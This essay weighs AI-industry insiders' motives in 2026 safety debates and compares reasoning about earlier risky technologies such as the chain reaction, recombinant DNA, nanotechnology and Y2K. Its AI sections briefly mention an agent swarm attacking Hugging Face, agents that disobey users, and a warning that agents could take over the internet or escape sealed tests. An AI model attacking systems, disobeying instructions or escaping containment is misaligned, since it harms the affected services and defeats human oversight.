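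All this applies to testimony, where the listener has to take someone's word. If she can check an argument herself, knowing who made it doesn't make it stronger or weaker. If the executive publishes a safety test that outsiders can repeat, his salary has no effect on the result. His motive is still a good reason to ask whether he ran twenty tests and published the best three, because outsiders would have to take his word that he didn't. Most people can't check technical arguments about AI, so motives matter more to them than to experts.

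### The employees' letter

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, takes the letter as unmistakable evidence that many employees are terrified of how fast AI research may soon go. Signing might seem brave, since slower progress could make employees' shares less valuable. But the letter asks only for the ability to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman is quoted suggesting, on a podcast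 that week, that companies might have to control the pace. An employee could therefore sign out of fear, to please her boss, or to help a company that had just had a very bad week.

The signatures also don't show that the signers agreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, thinks deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. thezvi admires the wording because people with very different views of the risk could accept it, but for the same reason, a signature reveals little about what any signer believes.

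thezvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The count can't show why these rates differ. Anthropic may attract more worried people, its employees may expect to benefit more from a slowdown, or they may have noticed that their chief executive had signed.

### A resignation two months early

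In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have become his to keep. He told her he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Researchers who had earlier left other companies over safety had mostly worked there for years and presumably kept their shares.

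The simplest explanation is that he meant what he said, but fame can also be a motive, and his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Some people suspected an organised publicity campaign. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, although he did not argue like someone protecting it. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which would probably have hurt OpenAI as much as its rivals.

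Giving up the equity may prove that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't prove that he was right. People have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure would lead to. His worry is a prediction, and outsiders can assess his reasons for it without having worked at Anthropic.

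Coxon is a better witness to what his colleagues believe. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose mild words in public but admit their fears in private. If so, a calm public statement from an executive is almost no evidence of what that executive believes. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His statement was awkward for his employer, though it also made his own field sound more important. It is much stronger evidence that insiders are afraid, as Coxon claimed, than that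 their fear is justified, because the two men had worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments.

### Laboratory heads call for a slowdown

A few days later, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and that a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and proposed that companies and then governments agree on limits. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they favoured a slower pace.

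Their critics suspected a business strategy. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, quote Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, who called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead may stay ahead. The timing also raised suspicion. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for selling its shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Telling investors that a product is powerful enough to threaten the world could attract them or scare them off. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), an analyst says that several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after the essay, but that Anthropic's sale could still be a "blockbuster".

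Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his proposing it is weak evidence that he is willing to make a sacrifice. But a frightened executive would also look for a plan that preserved commercial advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that nothing was stopping the companies from slowing down on their own. Coxon, however, said that people at Anthropic understand the risks but think they have to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. An executive who believed this would keep going however frightened he was, and so would one who only wanted the money, so the companies' failure to slow down doesn't show which motive their executives have.

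Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic. He also thinks that nobody can read the essay neutrally, because people who trust Amodei will find it responsible and people who don't will see it as more salesmanship. We would expect this split if a sincere executive and a cynical one were about equally likely to write such an essay.

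Sacrifices can be more informative, if they are real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He also says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond favorably too. The company therefore recovers some of what it gives up. A better test would be what it does when a safety measure is expensive and nobody outside will hear about it.

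Embedded evaluators might see such decisions, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. He argues that an evaluator who does the same work as the company's employees for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that if the company's backers pay her about as much as the employees earn, she will depend on those backers. Because this argument is about incentives, it would be just as strong if Amodei's motives were perfect.

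### Executives who objected

The objectors had interests of their own. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said AI companies were emphasising security problems because they planned to sell security products. Nvidia sells chips to companies racing to build AI, so he had a reason to oppose a slowdown whether or not it was needed. He might be right about the companies' motives, but the break-in at Hugging Face still happened. He also said companies should stop and get things right if a product is out of control, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.

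Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each company could slow down by itself when safety required it. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports him saying that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. This seems a bigger sacrifice than calling for everyone to slow down. He may sincerely think that coordination is unnecessary, but he may also want to avoid limits that would make it harder for Meta to catch up, and to show the public that companies behave well without new laws. The delay is consistent with all of these motives, and also with Muse not being ready.

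Researchers can test some of the claims from both sides without knowing the motives behind them. Zuckerberg expects users to reject agents that don't follow their instructions, so researchers could check whether less obedient agents lose customers. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Evaluators could use a sealed copy of a network to test how close agents are to being able to do this, if they can keep the agents inside it.

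## Earlier technologies as comparison cases

Nobody can yet check most claims about advanced AI. But people argued in similar ways about earlier technologies, and we now know what happened with some of them.

### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Rutherford's remark has become a standard example of expert overconfidence.

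Reports differ on how confidently Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic power. According to The Times, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called experiments that fired protons at atoms a very inefficient way to produce energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version in which he referred only to present means and present knowledge. But according to one biography, he added that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially useful. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported without qualification that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

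He was right about protons. Splitting a lithium atom released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. If each proton carried a million electron volts, experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

Rutherford also hedged. Around 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said in a lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford's denials were a deliberate attempt to delay a terrible weapon. If so, his most famous mistake wasn't a mistake of reasoning. But he gave a friend a different reason for sleeping soundly, which was that if such a thing were feasible, it would have happened long ago on this ancient planet. This was a poor argument,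 because people can arrange materials in ways that nature doesn't. (A chain reaction had in fact happened long ago, in uranium deposits in what is now Gabon, but nobody knew this until 1972.)

Other eminent physicists shared his doubts. Albert Einstein compared the experiments to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical nuclear energy seemed. The optimists had no better evidence. In 1900 a chemist wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles, and in 1933 a physicist in Berlin hoped to use lightning to bombard atoms. Neither side knew of a reaction that would keep itself going.

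Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in London. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know of such an element. Beryllium looked promising, but only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He couldn't raise the £2,000 he needed to test all the other elements, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. That month, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium.

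In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard said he had been aware of the dangers because he had read H. G. Wells, not because he was wise. In 1932 he had read Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. It impressed him, but he regarded it as fiction and didn't ask whether such things could happen. Once he had thought of the chain reaction, he knew from the novel what it might lead to, so he assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who worked with Szilard, called his reading of Wells the simple but incomplete answer to what had prepared him to invent the chain reaction.

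Wells's novel gave Szilard a possibility to keep in mind and a vivid idea of its consequences, but he rightly didn't treat it as evidence. Wells's bombs go on exploding for weeks, unlike real ones, and Szilard took his physics from physicists. Rutherford got less from the novel. He mentioned its bombs in a 1914 lecture and said that they did not seem at all promising. Szilard gave his account of the novel's influence from memory, more than twenty years later, though the secret patent supports it.

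In early 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to hide their work on uranium from Germany. Isidor Rabi told Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and put the chance at 10%. Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote if it means that people may die. Szilard didn't dispute the number, but he thought being cautious meant assuming the bomb would work, while Fermi thought it meant playing the possibility down. They could have had this disagreement even if they had both assigned the same probability.

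Better evidence came soon. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and in one afternoon on 3 March he and Walter Zinn showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi confirmed it with his own experiment, and he and Szilard were soon working together on a chain reaction. The physicists reasoned less well about secrecy. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois the results in confidence. Rabi favoured publishing partly because that physicist already knew them, which suggested that the secret was out.

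According to Badash and colleagues, many physicists thought an atomic bomb was so far off that the next generation would have to build it. In April 1939 Bohr said building one would take the entire efforts of a country. A year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed kilograms of the right kind of uranium rather than tons. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in 1945.

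### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

The bomb's designers also had to consider a danger that nobody could safely test. In July 1942 a small group including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski met in Berkeley, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to ignite the rest of the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

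Bethe checked the idea and concluded that it was extremely unlikely. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and claimed not to have believed the idea "from the first minute". Konopinski, Teller and a colleague later compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and the air still lost more energy than it produced at every temperature, so the fire would go out.

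Compton nevertheless seems to have had a number in mind. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites a 1959 interview with him. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the chance had turned out slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths and one in three million meant fewer than 800.

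Kent points out that the physicists' report gave no probability and no basis for calculating one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up his figure. Bethe may have been right, but people have repeated the figure for decades as though somebody had measured the risk.

Bethe told Horgan that at the first test he was completely certain the air would not ignite, and worried only that a part he had helped design would fail. He was right about the air, but in 1942 the same group had thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which they later found to be very difficult. The report on the atmosphere also recommended more work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. As with the particle colliders, most of the remaining risk was that the argument might be flawed.

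### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues described a simple way to put such DNA into bacteria, which would then copy it. Paul Berg had already planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. He put off the experiment after another biologist asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

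In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them genes from animal viruses. The signatories acknowledged that the dangers were potential and that there was little experimental evidence for them. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

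The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could resume. They still had very little data, so they ranked experiments by their guessed danger and matched the precautions to the ranking. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg feared that rough guesses would become fixed in law. Nearly everyone deciding was a scientist who might want to do such experiments, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

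People outside the field took part in the decision in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. At a crowded hearing in June 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, brought up Frankenstein and asked whether the scientists might produce an incurable disease or even a monster. Harvard's biologists were divided. The city suspended the riskier work and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The board included a nurse, a structural engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil company, but no molecular biologists. After months of hearings, it unanimously recommended allowing the research, with a few more precautions than the national rules required.

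By then, volunteers had swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In 1979 researchers reported giving mice bacteria that contained the DNA of a mouse virus. The virus infected mice easily by itself, but the bacteria hardly ever passed it on. Critics replied, fairly, that one virus in one strain of bacteria couldn't show that every experiment was safe. The US authorities relaxed the rules in stages, and in 1982 they approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health.

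This doesn't mean the fears were foolish. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had added a single gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile, and instead made a virus that killed even many vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the experiment showed that genetic engineering can make a germ more dangerous by accident.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted that people would one day build "assemblers", microscopic machines that could arrange molecules into almost anything, including copies of themselves. He imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to make a copy. If every copy did the same, the number of assemblers would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. Drexler wrote that in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, provided they didn't run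 out of material first. He used the name "gray goo" for the danger that such machines would devour everything.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build the machine. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that nobody can. He said that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would not fit, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells assemble molecules without them.

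Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in a chemistry magazine in 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes work, but asked how a machine would obtain the right ones and how it could make things like steel or silicon, since enzymes need water. Drexler replied that he meant machines that would push reactive molecules together mechanically, without enzymes. Smalley thought this ignored how chemistry works. Neither persuaded the other, and existing experiments did little to settle the dispute. In 1999 two researchers had used the tip of a microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. This showed that positioning molecules could work in one case, but it was still very far from an assembler.

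Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published the year before, is about a company that loses control of a swarm of microscopic robots that reproduce, learn and hunt people. Smalley ended his side of the exchange by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children". Children's fear has no bearing on whether assemblers are possible, but it mattered a lot to researchers who wanted public money for better materials and medicines. This gave them good reason to distance themselves from Drexler, whether or not his chemistry was sound.

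Crichton didn't start this. Drexler had coined "gray goo" himself, and a widely read magazine article had warned of it in 2000. But the novel probably helped fix attention on escaped swarms, when the harder question was whether any machine could assemble molecules as Drexler described. (In the experiment on nanotechnology described earlier, people divided over a balanced account that had nothing to do with swarms.)

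In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could make products more efficiently, and it could no more escape and reproduce than a printer can. They thought someone could in principle build a runaway replicator on purpose but was very unlikely to do so by accident. They considered deliberate misuse of the technology, such as in a new arms race, a more pressing danger. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". He had changed his mind about the likely design and the main danger, but not about whether molecular manufacturing was possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do. Nobody has built such a system since, which is consistent both with Smalley's view that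 it is impossible and with the view that it is possible but difficult.

### The Year 2000 problem

To save memory, many early programmers stored years as two digits. A program that read "00" as 1900 would calculate that someone born in 1940 was minus 40 years old in 2000, and might fail to pay her pension. The mistake was easy to understand and everyone knew when it would cause trouble, but nobody knew how many programs contained it, which of them mattered, or whether many small failures would combine into a large one.

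Forecasts about the Y2K bug varied widely. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, while the computer security researcher Ross Anderson wrote in late 1999 that there was no reason to panic. The US Commerce Department estimated that repairs would cost the country about $100 billion, and common worldwide estimates were several times higher. American politicians didn't divide much by party. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, appointed an official to coordinate the work, and a Republican and a Democrat led a special Senate committee on the problem. Television showed one disaster film about Y2K, but there was no equivalent of *The Terminator*.

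Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. The power stayed on and banks kept working. The United States briefly lost data from some spy satellites, apparently because of a faulty repair. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and nobody noticed for months.

People still disagree about why the Year 2000 computer bug caused so little disruption. Martyn Thomas, who led international work on the problem for the consultancy Deloitte, says the danger was real and the repairs prevented a disaster. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, since countries that had done far less, such as Italy and South Korea, had about as few problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries depended less on vulnerable computers, started late enough to learn from others, and used software that foreign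 suppliers had already fixed.

The dispute over whether Y2K repairs prevented a disaster can persist without fiction or party loyalty, mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened if every system had been left unrepaired. Both sides may also have motives for their views. Consultants would like to think their work averted a disaster, and a manager who refused to pay for repairs would like to think that decision was wise.

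### How to judge a prevented disaster

If computers keep working after extensive Y2K repairs, that is only weak evidence about how serious the original problem was. Suppose someone thinks the problem was equally likely to have been serious or minor. If it was serious, the chance of widespread failure was 80% without repairs and 10% with them. If it was minor, the chance was 1% either way. When a country that made the repairs avoids widespread failure, this person should lower their probability that the problem was serious only from 50% to 48%, because they would have expected that outcome in both cases.

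A country that did nothing tells her much more. If the problem was serious, a quiet night there had only a 20% chance, so her credence should fall to 17%. That is the strength of Quiggin's comparison. But if she thinks that country depended so little on vulnerable computers that even a serious problem had only a 30% chance of causing widespread failure there, her credence should fall only to 41%. The evidence about Italy is therefore only as good as her knowledge of Italian computers. (These figures are invented.)

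During the repairs, a company could set the clock on an isolated copy of its old system forward to January 2000 and watch what happened. Many did this, and some of their programs failed. A full record of such tests, including the programs that worked, would be better evidence of the danger than how little went wrong when the date changed. It still wouldn't show what happens when thousands of different systems fail at once, and companies had little reason to keep publishing such records once the danger had passed.

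Recombinant DNA research made it possible to test whether precautions were needed, which the Year 2000 problem did not. Under the strict early rules, the absence of epidemics might have meant that the experiments were safe or that the precautions worked. Authorities then relaxed the rules, and researchers did far more experiments, still without an epidemic. This made it much less plausible that precautions had prevented epidemics from the kinds of experiments covered by the relaxed rules. Relaxing rules is a sensible way to learn only if the first accident would be small enough to survive, so people can't use it to find out whether precautions against human extinction are necessary.

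The same difficulty could arise with AI. If companies spend heavily on controlling their systems and no catastrophe follows, some people will credit the precautions and others will say there was never any danger. A record, kept from the start, of what the systems did in sealed tests with the precautions switched off would help show which group was right.

### Comparing the cases

The last column of the table rates how well people reasoned, not whether they turned out to be right. Good reasoning here means saying plainly when a danger is only possible, answering the objection an opponent actually made, and changing one's mind when evidence arrives.

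| Case | Abstractness | Fiction | Politics | Stakes | Speed of feedback | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | High until 1939 | One influential novel | Fear of Germany, not party conflict | Cities, and briefly everyone | None for years, then weeks | Mixed, then mostly good |
| Recombinant DNA | Moderate | Frankenstein | Mostly local | Possible epidemics | A few years | Mostly good |
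| Nanotechnology | High | Gray goo and *Prey* | A fight over funding | Everyone, in the worst case | Almost none | Poor in public, better in papers |
| Year 2000 | Low | Very little | Very little | Economic disruption | Quick for one program, none on the whole system until the date | Good in repairs, poor in many forecasts |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Recombinant DNA gets "moderate" for abstractness because the method was real and ordinary but the feared diseases were hypothetical. The reasoning about it rates fairly well because the scientists admitted how little they knew and a board of non-specialists learned the subject, even though the mayor had warned of monsters. Nanotechnology rates poorly because the best-known debate about it kept returning to a design that one side had disowned, though Drexler's 2004 revision was an honest response to criticism. A harsher judge might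 give a lower rating to the physicists of the 1930s, whose arguments ranged from careful proton measurements to a remark about an ancient planet.

Fiction has no consistent effect across these cases. It helped Szilard imagine consequences, and he then looked elsewhere for evidence. It hurt the debate on nanotechnology, where an image of killer swarms became a reason to shun the whole subject. The Year 2000 problem involved almost no fiction, politics or abstraction, yet experts have argued about it for more than twenty years. That is hard to explain if the difficulty of reasoning about a technology comes only from special features like these.

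The availability of feedback explains the cases better, especially within each one. Physicists who could only speculate about chain reactions in 1938 had largely settled by the spring of 1939 whether uranium released neutrons, although the subject was just as frightening and war was closer. Biologists stopped relying on guesses about *E. coli* once volunteers had swallowed it. Programmers could agree that a particular program was broken because they could run it, but people still argue about how much the repairs mattered because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Smalley and Drexler had no decisive test available and never agreed. This pattern supports the general-limits explanation, but an experiment can make people agree by giving them the answer without making them better at reasoning about the next question.

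Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, though. Nanotechnology was abstract, heavily fictionalised and short of feedback, so any of these could explain its poor rating. The ratings also depend on hindsight. If uranium had released too few neutrons for a chain reaction, Szilard would seem to have been misled by Wells's fiction for five years.

Hindsight also affects which cases people remember. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger of superhuman AI, moves quickly from Szilard's idea in the street to Fermi's "Nuts!" It is a good story for anyone whose warnings experts dismiss. But experts have also dismissed many warnings that were wrong, and people rarely write about those. A sceptic could use gray goo, or the radium bicycle lamps that never came into use, to tell an equally good story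 with the opposite moral.
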